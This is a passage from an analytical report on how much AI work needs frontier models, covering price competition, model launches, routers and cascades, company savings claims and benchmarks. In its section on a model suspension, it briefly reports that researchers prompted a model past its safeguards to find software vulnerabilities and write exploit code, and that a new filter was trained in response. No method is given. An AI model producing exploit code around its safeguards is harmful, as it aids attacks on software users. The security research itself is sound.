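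A more basic limitation for judging frontier need is that the estimate measures how readily buyers move between two hosts of the same open model, which doesn't show whether a Claude customer would accept a cheaper model. The method is hard to extend to closed models because their prices rarely change. Weighted by tokens, open models changed price in 10.5% of weekly observations and closed models in 0.9%. The estimate also relies on list prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which repeats parts of the analysis with more detailed OpenRouter records, points out that data scraped from public pages doesn't show whether customers actually paid the list price.

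### Closed models with a better, cheaper alternative

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, count a closed model as dominated in a given week if an open model available that week scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. For example, the open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (0.75 to 0.67) and on coding problems (0.52 to 0.46). Qwen 235B cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more.

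The authors took 14 weeks of OpenRouter traffic from the summer of 2025 and, on paper, moved all the tokens of each dominated model to an open model that beat it. They did this for four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement: the best score, the lowest price, or the best ratio of the two. If tᵢ is the number of tokens on model i, pᵢ its price and pᵢ\* the price of its replacement, then

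share of spending saved = Σ tᵢ(pᵢ − pᵢ\*) ÷ Σ tⱼpⱼ

The first sum covers only dominated models, and the second covers all models. The number of tokens stays the same, so the average price falls by the same percentage as spending. The saving ranged from 57.4% to 80.0%, with a median of 70.6%, and average benchmark scores rose by about 14%. Nagle and Yue put the whole 2025 market for this kind of access at $35.1 billion, which gives

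$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion

Buyers can't save more by switching than they spent on models that had a better, cheaper open alternative, so the result implies that at the median those models received at least 70.6% of spending. If benchmark scores captured everything that buyers required, no more than about 30% of spending in mid-2025 would have needed an expensive closed model.

The dollar figure is much less certain than the percentage. Nagle and Yue call their market sizes order-of-magnitude estimates, and their two other methods give savings of $30.2 billion and $42.6 billion. Their preferred figure starts from a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, which they interpret as showing $8.6 billion of spending in the first half of 2025. Demirer and colleagues cite the same firm for a rise in spending from $3.5 billion at the start of the year to $8.4 billion by the middle.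 If those are annual rates and growth continued at the same pace, the full-year market was only about $9.5 billion and the saving about $6.7 billion.

The calculation also assumes that the replacement uses the same number of tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about a later open model, GLM-5.2, reports that the model used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000. A replacement that costs a tenth as much per token but uses 2.6 times as many tokens would save 74% rather than 90%.

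Several of the most heavily used dominated models, including Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Grok Code Fast 1, were already cheap, so some of the projected switching is from one cheap model to another. Claude Sonnet was also among the most heavily used, and Claude probably accounted for most of the spending. In one September week, Anthropic received $2.7 million of the $4.2 million that OpenRouter customers spent on leading closed models.

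### Why buyers left the savings unused

In a statistical comparison, Nagle and Yue also found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. They treat the gap as the value of factors missing from their data, not as irrational, and suggest switching costs, brand, trust and reluctance to use foreign models. Demirer and colleagues add privacy, customer support and the possibility that the benchmarks miss real differences in quality.

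The 2025 data couldn't separate these explanations. The shift to open models in 2026 helps separate them, because anything that stayed the same over that period can't explain the shift.

Switching models on a gateway already took almost no technical work in 2025, so the technical work can't have kept gateway customers from switching. The cost of testing a new model is a more likely reason, because agents made many bills large enough for testing to be worthwhile.

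Distrust of foreign models also looks weak among gateway customers. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than half by summer. Large companies may be more cautious, since only about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway had an open model in production in June.

Reliability is harder to assess. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured open models on different hosts in late 2025 and found that speed, context length and error handling varied materially, even for the same model. Buyers can't tell from a benchmark score which host will fail at busy times. Hosting may have improved in 2026, or buyers may have learned which hosts to avoid, but nobody seems to have measured how much either contributed to the shift.

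The best-supported explanation is that the benchmarks missed some of what buyers were paying for. Gemini Flash and Claude Sonnet both counted as dominated in 2025, but on Vercel's gateway in 2026, Google lost much of its traffic to DeepSeek while Anthropic kept most of the spending. Open models earned little there until GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which their developers built for long agent tasks. If brand or habit had been the main obstacle to switching, it should have protected Google too. The benchmarks that Nagle and Yue used consist of exam questions, short coding problems and people's preferences between chat replies, so they can miss ways that an agent fails when it works for hours.

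This comparison is imperfect because the 2026 models were newer versions and Google's customers may care more about price. But it suggests that the $24.8 billion combined two kinds of saving. Buyers have since made much of the saving that was available on cheap closed models. To get a good part of the larger saving on Claude, they would have had to accept worse results, at least in 2025.

### Who loses demand when a model launches

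A model launch gives buyers a new option on a known date, so economists can see which existing models lose traffic. Demirer and colleagues examined the 20 days before and after six launches on OpenRouter. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected. Claude 4 Sonnet's traffic likewise came from 3.7, although many customers kept using 3.7.

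By contrast, the cheap models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little visible effect on their rivals, and total use grew. Grok Code Fast 1, also cheap, took a very large share within a week, helped by a popular coding app that offered it free, while use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its previous trend. The clearest sign of competition between developers came with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model, when growth in use of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model leveled off, though neither saw a sudden drop. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, which summarizes a workshop where Fradkin presented this work, also concludes that new models rarely draw their demand from other developers' customers.

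Each new Sonnet cost about the same as the last, so Claude's customers were getting a better model for the same money. Their choice doesn't show that they needed Claude, because we can't tell from it whether they would have paid more for the improvement or accepted something worse for less.

Fast growth also makes losses to rivals hard to see. OpenRouter's traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). In such a market, a model's traffic can keep growing even as a new rival takes work it would otherwise have received. Vercel describes demand for Kimi K3 as new rather than diverted because older Kimi models lost little traffic, but that shows only that K3 took little traffic from them. Some of K3's traffic may have come from Claude or GPT.

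### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Model withdrawals are rarer than launches and potentially more informative, because customers have to find a substitute. The main example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about twice as much as GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web. Within four days, customers on Vercel's gateway were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable public model.

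On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few partners could use. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards shouldn't be grounds for a recall.

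The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

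*Quantitative Analysis* concluded from OpenRouter data that GLM-5.2 had in the meantime taken most of the work Anthropic lost. The table gives each developer's share of tokens by week.

| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change over the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 points |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
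| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |

The figures don't support that conclusion well. MiniMax, which had no models suspended, lost more share than Anthropic. Anthropic's weekly volume fell by only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion, and was still about a trillion higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. The zeros for Z.ai are also wrong according to the post's own daily figures, which show Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of traffic.

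In the daily figures, GLM's traffic fell right after the suspension, to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day from June 13 to June 15. It should have risen then if people had moved from Fable 5 to GLM. It jumped to 262 billion on June 16, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, so most of GLM's growth looks like the effect of that launch, which happened to come four days after the suspension.

Opus 4.8 is the most likely destination for most of the work, though no public data track individual customers. Fable 5's users had access to it, and many had probably been using it a week earlier. Some spending seems to have disappeared. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway was 65% in May, 61% in June and 65% in July. Hammond (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that the suspension was largely responsible for slower revenue growth in June.

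When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Vercel's explanation is that the work returned with different customers. The share of new teams could be this high even if none of the first users had found substitutes and left. For example, if 100 teams tried Fable 5 in its first four days, and all of them were among 1,000 teams that used it in July, nine in ten of the July teams would still be new. Vercel hasn't published the proportion of June's teams that returned, which is needed to tell how many left.

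The matching volumes may be largely a coincidence. Use was still growing quickly when the suspension began, so the earlier level wasn't a stable measure of demand. Many launch-week users were probably trying the model out, as seems to have happened with GLM 5.2, whose customer count on Vercel's gateway grew much faster than its token use in the first two weeks. Teams that wrote code also had a new reason to avoid the model, since the filter now interrupted more of their work. Anthropic restored access through its own services before Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so companies that normally bought Claude from one of those clouds may have used a gateway in the meantime.

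The suspension is weak evidence about need in any case, because nobody had depended on Fable 5 for more than four days. On June 8, people were still doing the same tasks another way or not doing them at all. Losing Opus 4.8 for three weeks would have been a far better test.

Later demand for Fable 5 is more informative. Hammond reports that by late August it accounted for only about 11% of what Ramp's business customers spent on Anthropic, and that Opus 5 had overtaken it, as it had on Vercel's gateway. Analysts and investors told him the main reasons were that Fable was expensive and older models could do most business work. But Ramp's economist, Kharazian, also mentioned data retention rules. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse, so some companies may have avoided the model even where their work needed it.

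### What would identify need

Demirer and colleagues say that the ideal experiment for their launch studies would give some users access to a model at random and withhold it from others. A gateway could do this with customers who agree. It would send a random share of their frontier requests to a cheaper model without telling them which ones, then record how often they accept the answer, ask again or correct it. For work such as accounting, where errors surface slowly, the gateway would have to track the results for months.

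A gateway could measure how readily customers switch between models by randomly offering some a discount on a cheaper model and others a discount on Claude, then comparing what they buy. Closed models' prices change too rarely for economists to learn this from ordinary data, although a few large cuts, such as the one Selland recorded in August 2026, could partly substitute for the experiment.

Companies could also learn more from records they already have. Vercel and OpenRouter know which customers used Fable 5 before June 12, which models they used while it was suspended, and which of them came back. Comparing these customers with similar ones who never tried Fable 5 would separate the effect of the suspension from that of GLM-5.2's launch, since the launch affected both groups.

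## Tests that send easy requests to cheaper models

The most direct way to find out whether a request needs a frontier model is to give it to both a frontier model and a cheaper one and compare the answers. Researchers have done this with tens of thousands of requests in order to build routers, which send each request to the cheapest model that should handle it well enough. In published tests, routers have cut costs by about 20% to more than 90%, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The biggest savings come from short questions with clear answers. On long software tasks, which account for much of the spending, the savings are smaller and there is less evidence.

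### How a router decides

A router chooses which model gets a request before any model answers it. It estimates how likely the expensive model is to do better than the cheap one, and uses the expensive model if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The buyer sets the threshold, and a lower one sends more requests to the expensive model.

A cascade sends every request to a cheap model first. It then checks the answer, for example with a confidence score or a separate model, and sends the request to a more expensive model if the answer looks doubtful. A cascade has more information than a router because it can examine an actual answer. But the buyer pays for the cheap model's attempt every time, and waits for both models whenever the first answer is rejected.

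Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, prove what the best rule looks like when a buyer can afford to send up only a fixed share of requests. Let q be the probability that the cheap model's answer is right, and t the probability that the expensive model's answer would be. The expected gain from sending the request up is

Δ = t − q

The best rule sends every request with Δ above a threshold τ to the more expensive model, with τ set so that total cost stays within the budget. A request that both models would probably fail has a small Δ, so it should stay with the cheaper model even though the answer will probably be wrong.

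Cost depends on the share of requests sent up, α. If a request costs c on the cheap model and C on the expensive one, and the router or check itself costs k, the average cost is

router: (1 − α)c + αC + k

cascade: c + αC + k

These formulas assume that hard and easy requests cost the same on a given model. Hard ones are often longer, so real savings tend to be lower. Accuracy depends on which requests go up as well as how many:

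accuracy = (cheap model's accuracy) + α × (average gain on the requests sent up)

For example, suppose a request costs 1 cent on the cheap model and 10 cents on the expensive one. Out of 100 requests, both models get 70 right, only the expensive model gets another 15 right, only the cheap model gets 3 right, and neither gets the remaining 12 right. A router sends 30 of the requests to the expensive model, including 10 of the 15 that only the expensive model gets right and 1 of the 3 that only the cheap model gets right. Leaving out k, the results are as follows.

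| Policy | Sent up | Accuracy | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap model | 0% | 73% | 1.00¢ |
| Requests chosen at random | 30% | 76.6% | 3.70¢ |
| Router | 30% | 82% | 3.70¢ |
| Cascade that sends up the same requests | 30% | 82% | 4.00¢ |
| Perfect choice | 15% | 88% | 2.35¢ |
| Always the expensive model | 100% | 85% | 10.00¢ |

This router raises errors from 15 to 18 per 100 requests, an increase of a fifth, though a seller could truthfully advertise it as delivering 96% of the quality for 37% of the cost. By Zellinger and Thomson's formula, saving 6.3 cents a request justifies the extra errors only if each one costs less than $2.10. The expensive model still accounts for 81% of the spending, even though the router sends 70% of requests to the cheap one.

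### What a perfect router would save

Researchers call the "perfect choice" row an oracle. They calculate it after every model has answered every question, by assigning each question to the cheapest model that got it right. This gives an upper limit on how much routing could save.

Two early systems, FrugalGPT (a cascade from 2023) and RouteLLM (a router from 2024), made the idea popular. According to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor that summarizes this research, FrugalGPT matched a leading model's performance at up to 98% lower cost. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with just 80 questions, RouteLLM needed to send only 26% of questions to GPT-4, then a frontier model, to reach 95% of GPT-4's score. With more training data, it needed to send only 14%.

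A much larger test set, RouterBench, contains 36,497 questions with recorded answers from 11 models, most of them from 2023. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) found that an oracle would send 52.8% of these questions to models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and only 2.0% to GPT-4.

That 2.0% is a poor estimate of how much work needed GPT-4. Before calculating it, Agrawal and Gupta removed every question that all 11 models got wrong, and those are the questions most likely to need a better model. About two thirds of the remaining questions come from two multiple-choice tests with four options each. If 11 models all guessed at random on such a question, at least one would be right 96% of the time, and the oracle would credit the cheapest lucky guesser. Something like this seems to have happened. Mistral-7B scored about 26% on both tests, barely better than guessing, yet the oracle gave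 it 28.9% of all questions. (The paper also gives Mistral-7B an overall score of 57%, which doesn't fit its scores on the individual tests.)

Real routers do much worse than the oracle because they have to choose a model in advance. On 5,193 test questions, GPT-4 alone scored 81.2% and cost $17.24, while the oracle scored 94.5% for $1.27. Agrawal and Gupta's router scored 79.4% for $1.41 when set to balance cost and accuracy, and 84.3% for $5.78 when set to ignore cost. The two settings still cost 92% and 66% less than GPT-4 alone, and the second scored higher than GPT-4 because other models were better on some questions.

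### When the cheap model is already strong

Oracles also overstate what routing can achieve because models answer partly at random. Suppose two models each get a certain question right half the time. If a benchmark records one answer from each, there is a 75% chance that at least one is right and the oracle counts the question as solved. A router has to choose one model, so it will be right only half the time.

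In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) measured this in November using 30 answers per problem from each of three open-weight models on 500 mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model with 70 billion parameters, got 76.2% right. Two newer reasoning models from Nvidia, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, each got 96.1% right. A perfect router that knew each model's success rate on every problem would have reached 97.4%, only 1.27 percentage points better than always using the smallest model. An oracle based on one recorded answer per model would have scored anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers were recorded. Asking the smallest model three times produced at least one right answer about as often as asking all three models once.

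For a buyer with problems like these, testing whether one small model can do the whole job is more useful than building a router. The result doesn't show how much work needs a frontier model, because none of the three models was at the frontier in late 2026 and the problems are easy for current models.

The smallest model's answers were also about four times as long as the 70-billion-parameter model's, with a median of 1,890 tokens against 463. Chen capped answers at 65,536 tokens, and 31 of the 45,000 reached the cap, mostly because the model was repeating itself. Six of these came from the 70-billion-parameter model, and they made up 60% of its total on a measure of computation that rises with the square of an answer's length. They would make up a much smaller share of a bill charged by the token.

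### Routing without an answer key

Most routers learn from questions with known answers. Companies rarely have an answer key for their own work, and it may take days to discover that an agent made a bad choice at one step of a task. Noorani and colleagues therefore replace the unknown probabilities in Δ with something a company can measure, which is how often the models disagree:

score = P(expensive model's answer differs from the cheap model's) − P(two answers from the expensive model differ)

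The second term matters when the expensive model's answers vary. Suppose it gives one answer 90% of the time and the cheap model's answer the other 10%. The two models then disagree 90% of the time, but two answers from the expensive model differ only 18% of the time, so the score is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72 and the request should go to the expensive model. If the expensive model instead spreads its answers evenly over ten options, one of which is the cheap model's, the two models still disagree 90% of the time, but two answers from the expensive model also differ 90% of the time. The score is then zero, and using the expensive model would probably waste money.

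The predictor of this score is trained on answers that the models generate, so nobody has to mark them. On three benchmarks, the probabilities were also estimated directly from many repeated answers. When the budget allowed no more than 40% of requests to go to the expensive model, choosing them by the score worked better than choosing them by the exact probability that the cheap model would be wrong, because the second method uses part of the budget on requests that the expensive model will also get wrong.

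The method treats the expensive model's answers as correct, so it works best when that model is accurate. If the expensive model always gives the same wrong answer and the cheap one is right, the score will be high, and routing the request to the expensive model will make the result worse. A low score shows only that the cheap model matches the expensive one, which is often enough for a buyer deciding whether to switch.

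### Agents and long tasks

Tests on single questions leave out the work that uses the most tokens. LiteLLM, which sells routing software, tested its own router against Claude Opus 5 on five sets of short questions and one set of real software problems.

| Test | Router | Opus 5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 81% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 65% |
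| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 34 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 64% |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 36 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 57% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 56% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software problems) | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 21% |

LiteLLM puts the overall saving at 40%, with a pass rate of 91.8% instead of 94.5% (18 failures instead of 12). The software problems were 9% of the requests but 55% of Opus 5's cost, and the router saved least on them. It saved 63% on the five short sets together. A company that used models mostly for software work would therefore save much less than 40%.

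The difference on software was two problems, which is too small to show whether the router really did worse. Two AI models judged the software answers, and one of them was Opus 5, the model the router was being compared with.

Routing looks more promising for tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other software. In a test on five benchmarks of tool calls, a small router scored 82.9%, about the same as the best single model (82.3%), and cut costs by 84%. An oracle that always picked the best model for each call would have scored 89.4%. The best single model still got more than one call in six wrong, and one extra zero in a call can make a stock order ten times too large.

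A router can also switch models during a task. In LiteLLM's *Subtask-Specific Routing*, Khalil notes that a coding agent spends most of its turns reading files, searching and running tests. His experimental router, which picks a model for each phase of the work, matched Opus 5 on part of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark at 46% lower cost. Choosing one model per request saved 21%. In such a system, most steps can run on a cheap model even though the task as a whole still needs a frontier model.

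These percentages can leave out the cost of switching models in the middle of a task. Each model keeps its own cache, so the new model has to read the whole record for the first time. At the prices given earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 charges 2 cents to reread a 100,000-token record from its cache, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash charges 3 cents to read it for the first time. A single step that adds 200 tokens of output therefore costs 2.8 cents with Fable and 3.0 cents with DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek is the far cheaper model. Switching saves money only if DeepSeek then does several steps in a row.

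### Adapting the cheap model to the job

Routing tests usually give every model the same instructions. This can make cheap models look worse than they need to, because different models fail in different ways on the same prompt. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a December experiment on a banking benchmark that adapted the instructions to each model and tested three budget settings. In one configuration, difficult situations also went to a larger model. One setup matched a frontier model at 7% of its running cost. That figure leaves out the developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which a benchmark provides but many companies would have to build.

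Training a small model for one job can work even better. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha at Airbnb trained an open-weight model with about 2 billion effective parameters to screen content for violations of the company's policy on pricing and payments. They trained it on Airbnb's own examples and compared it with much larger models on 10,000 other examples. It matched the quality of frontier models in under a tenth of a second at about 1% of the cost. They say that without such training, small models often miss distinctions that matter for the product.

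Airbnb's test is among the best evidence that a real workload doesn't need a frontier model, because it used the company's own task and examples the model hadn't seen in training. But the task is narrow and has a fixed set of answers. Airbnb's systems call the model thousands of times a minute, and even 1,000 calls a minute would be 1.4 million a day. A few workloads like this can make up most of a company's requests but only a small share of the work it does.

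The table compares the main tests with what the expensive model would have achieved.

| Source | Task | Quality against the expensive model | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, from IntuitionLabs | chat questions | 95% of GPT-4's score | more than half |
| Agrawal and Gupta, balanced setting | mostly exam questions | 79.4% against 81.2% | 92% |
| LiteLLM | five sets of short questions | 93.5% against 95.5% | 63% |
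| LiteLLM | software problems | 75% against 85% | 21% |
| Khalil | software problems, routed by phase | equal | 46% |
| Nambiar | banking benchmark | equal | 93% |
| Gibson and Elmalaha | screening content | equal | about 99% |

### What companies report

According to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026), which draws on an interview in The Information, AT&T used LiteLLM's routers to cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%. Open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama handled 40% of employees' queries, and AT&T wanted to raise that share to between 60% and 70% in the coming years.

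Other reports of AT&T's figures differ. 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which retells a Financial Times story in Chinese, applies the 40% to all of AT&T's AI workloads, with a one-year timeline for reaching 70%. The headline of 東洋経済オンライン's *アメリカ企業の｢オープンAI離れ｣｢アンソロピック離れ｣が始まった AT&TはAI関連コストを80%削減* (2026), a New York Times story in Japanese, puts the cut in AI costs at 80%. The 56% saving was a maximum for certain tasks, so it may not measure the same thing as the 80%.

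A 2% fall in quality is more serious when quality starts higher. It would nearly double the number of errors if 98% of answers had been right, but raise it by only 3% if 60% had been right.

AT&T's plans also don't imply that it needs frontier models less. The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that the company wants to keep employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat. If their share of queries fell from 60% to 35% while spending on them and the cost per query stayed the same, total queries would have to grow by about 70%.

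Harvey, a legal AI company, uses a cascade in which the open model GLM-5.2 does the routine work and can call Claude Fable 5 when it judges a task too hard, according to a Wall Street Journal report from July, retold in 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026). Harvey's president said the company was working out how to cut costs sharply while keeping or improving performance, but the story doesn't give the share of tasks passed to Fable 5. The design relies on GLM-5.2 to recognize its own limits, so if it misreads a contract with confidence, it won't call Fable 5 to check the reading.

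The same story describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding app. Building a web browser from scratch cost slightly more than $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with Cursor's Composer model working alongside Claude Opus 4.8. That is a saving of about 87% on a long task, but it is only one project, and Cursor sells Composer. Opus 4.8 was also near the frontier, so the cheaper setup reduced the use of leading models but did not eliminate it.

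潘 writes in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* that McCarthy Building, a construction company, reported using 60% fewer tokens than in the same quarter a year earlier and credited Evolve, a routing tool from Palantir. Moving a request to a cheaper model lowers the price per token but doesn't by itself reduce the number of tokens. Evolve also rewrites prompts and stops software from sending the same request twice, and these changes are more likely to explain the drop than routing is.

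Figures on how often commercial routers use leading models are rare. According to 潘, OpenRouter's automatic router picked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only about 10% of the time, and the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time. Customers set the balance between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10, so the 10% partly reflects their settings. People who choose an automatic router probably also have easier work or less money than those who ask for a model by name.

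At the bank Revolut, a cheaper model seems to have led staff to find new uses for AI. Some engineers had used up large Claude budgets without a clear return, so the company set limits, and engineers began saving their tokens for difficult code. Revolut then ran GLM models on its own chips. AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026), a summary of a Revolut manager's talk, reports that engineers became about 60% faster at coding after the change, though the comparison can't separate the new model's effect from other causes. The manager attributes the gain to cheap access, which he says led people to hand over emails, tickets and documents as well as code. If he is right, many of the tokens GLM processed came from new uses rather than work that Claude had been doing.

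According to the headline of *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI* (Hale, 2026), Revolut is cutting out Claude "entirely", but according to the summary of the talk, frontier services are still available for exceptions.

Tinder's chief technology officer told the Financial Times that models such as Astra and Fable are already good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. Even the best models can't yet do the other 10% well. The 90% figure doesn't measure how much of Tinder's work needs a frontier model, because it doesn't show how many of those tasks a cheaper model could do. Tinder has a strong reason to find out, since its projected AI spending for the year rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July.

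### How sellers choose their examples

Many of the published savings figures come from companies that sell routing or small models, and the business is large enough to affect what they publish. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reported in August that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy the routing company OpenRouter for more than $8 billion.

Ramp, which publishes the spending data that Kharazian analyzes, also sells a router and advertises an average saving of 40%. In the example on its website, one session cost $45.62 instead of $297.85, a saving of 85%. Palantir describes a single case in which Evolve cut the computing cost by 97% by moving work from GPT-5.1 to the tiny GPT-5.4 Nano. Neither example includes a range of results, so a buyer can't tell how unusual it is.

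The result of such a test also depends on which model the cheaper one is compared with. *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the software company Backbase tested its own 12-billion-parameter model for seven months at a large American bank. Over 3,297 customer interactions, the model's resolution rate was 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. A live test this long is better evidence than most sellers provide. But Nagle and Yue had already found an open model that beat GPT-4.1 on benchmarks in the summer of 2025, so beating GPT-4.1 in 2026 doesn't show that a bank can do without current frontier models.

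Shriyash Upadhyay, who founded the routing company Martian, told The Information that complex routers sometimes get impressive benchmark scores but don't perform as well in real use. He added that even a good router struggles to pick the best model from a user's first message.

### Surveys of firms that watch their budgets

Surveys show widespread concern about cost but little about which tasks firms have moved to cheaper models. In June 2026, UBS analysts found that about 60% of the firms they had contacted had limited AI spending in some way. The main measure was a limit on token use, according to 财新网's *瑞银：60%的企业正通过设立“护栏”机制控制AI支出* (2026). 赵's headline, *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出，企业转向低成本模型与开源中国模型*, pairs the 60% with a shift to low-cost and open-source Chinese models, so readers could easily mistake it for the share of firms that switched. UBS did describe some switching, including a large global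 bank that ran Alibaba's open Qwen model on its own machines to reduce its reliance on Claude.

The follow-up in August found that firms were not cutting AI spending overall. 赵 reports in *瑞银企业调研：AI支出依旧强劲，“自建”软件已成趋势，数据管理层至关重要* that GPT and Claude were still the main choices among the firms UBS spoke to, most of which were large and outside the technology industry. Some firms now move employees to a weaker and slower model once they use up their allowance. As with other spending caps, this does not show that the weaker model is good enough.

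EY (2026) found in July that most senior leaders in its American survey were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs. The Business Times' *Cheaper AI is better* (2026) lists Satya Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, sells smaller, cheaper models, among the executives who say such models can handle a big share of corporate needs.

Privacy can be a motive as well as cost. Digital Realty, a data center company, sends some internal data only to open models on its own machines, so that customers' data never reaches an outside frontier model. That choice would make sense even if the frontier model did the job better.

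### From routed requests to frontier need

The share of requests that a router sends to the expensive model isn't an estimate of how many need a frontier model. In the example at the start of this section, the router sent 30% of requests to the expensive model, but only 15% of all requests needed it, and the router sent five of those to the cheaper model. The share overstates need when a router is set to avoid poor answers and understates it when the router is set to save money.

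Most of the tests also use questions that have a known answer and that the model can answer in one reply. Cheap models handle these requests best, and buyers can check them most easily. An agent's small errors can add up over a long task, so a good score on each step doesn't guarantee a good result at the end.

Outside a benchmark, a company may not notice that its router has made answers worse. Suppose staff catch one error in three. In the same example, the errors they notice rise from 5 to 6 per 100 requests. In a sample of 500 requests, staff would notice 30 errors instead of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The company would conclude that quality had held up, although the sample contained 15 more errors. To find out whether quality has fallen, a company has to check a random sample of answers thoroughly, including ones that nobody complained about.

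The published savings also leave out the cost of building and maintaining a router. LiteLLM's router saved $7.10 per 1,000 requests on its mix of tests. At that rate, a company that spent $50,000 on engineers' time to set up and test a router would need about 7 million requests to earn the money back. It would have to repeat some of the testing whenever a model or a price changed, and on Vercel's gateway a model's half-life is now six weeks. For a company with modest volumes, sending everything to a frontier model can cost less overall, even when most of the requests don't need one.

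## Benchmarks of which tasks cheaper models can do

Routing tests mostly use questions that a model can answer in one reply. Several research groups have built benchmarks from longer jobs that companies pay people to do, such as drawing a floor plan or analyzing a set of accounts. The best models usually score much higher than cheaper models on these benchmarks, but still fail many of the jobs. Open-weight models tend to reach a given frontier score three to six months later.

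### From a benchmark to an estimate of need

A benchmark whose tasks resemble paid work can serve as the test that Selland proposes, which looks for the cheapest model that passes each task. Among the tasks that AI can do at all,

frontier need = tasks that only frontier models pass ÷ tasks that any model passes

Tasks that every model fails are not in the formula, because buying a better model wouldn't get them done.

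The developers of Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, run a small benchmark of 21 programming tasks. Each model attempts each task three times, and hidden checks determine which attempts work. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash passed 52 of 63 attempts (83%) for $3.31 in total, or about 6.4 cents per success. Grok 4.6 also scored 83% but cost about 15 times as much. A buyer who can accept 83% has no reason to pay for Grok, but neither model is good enough for a buyer who needs 95%.

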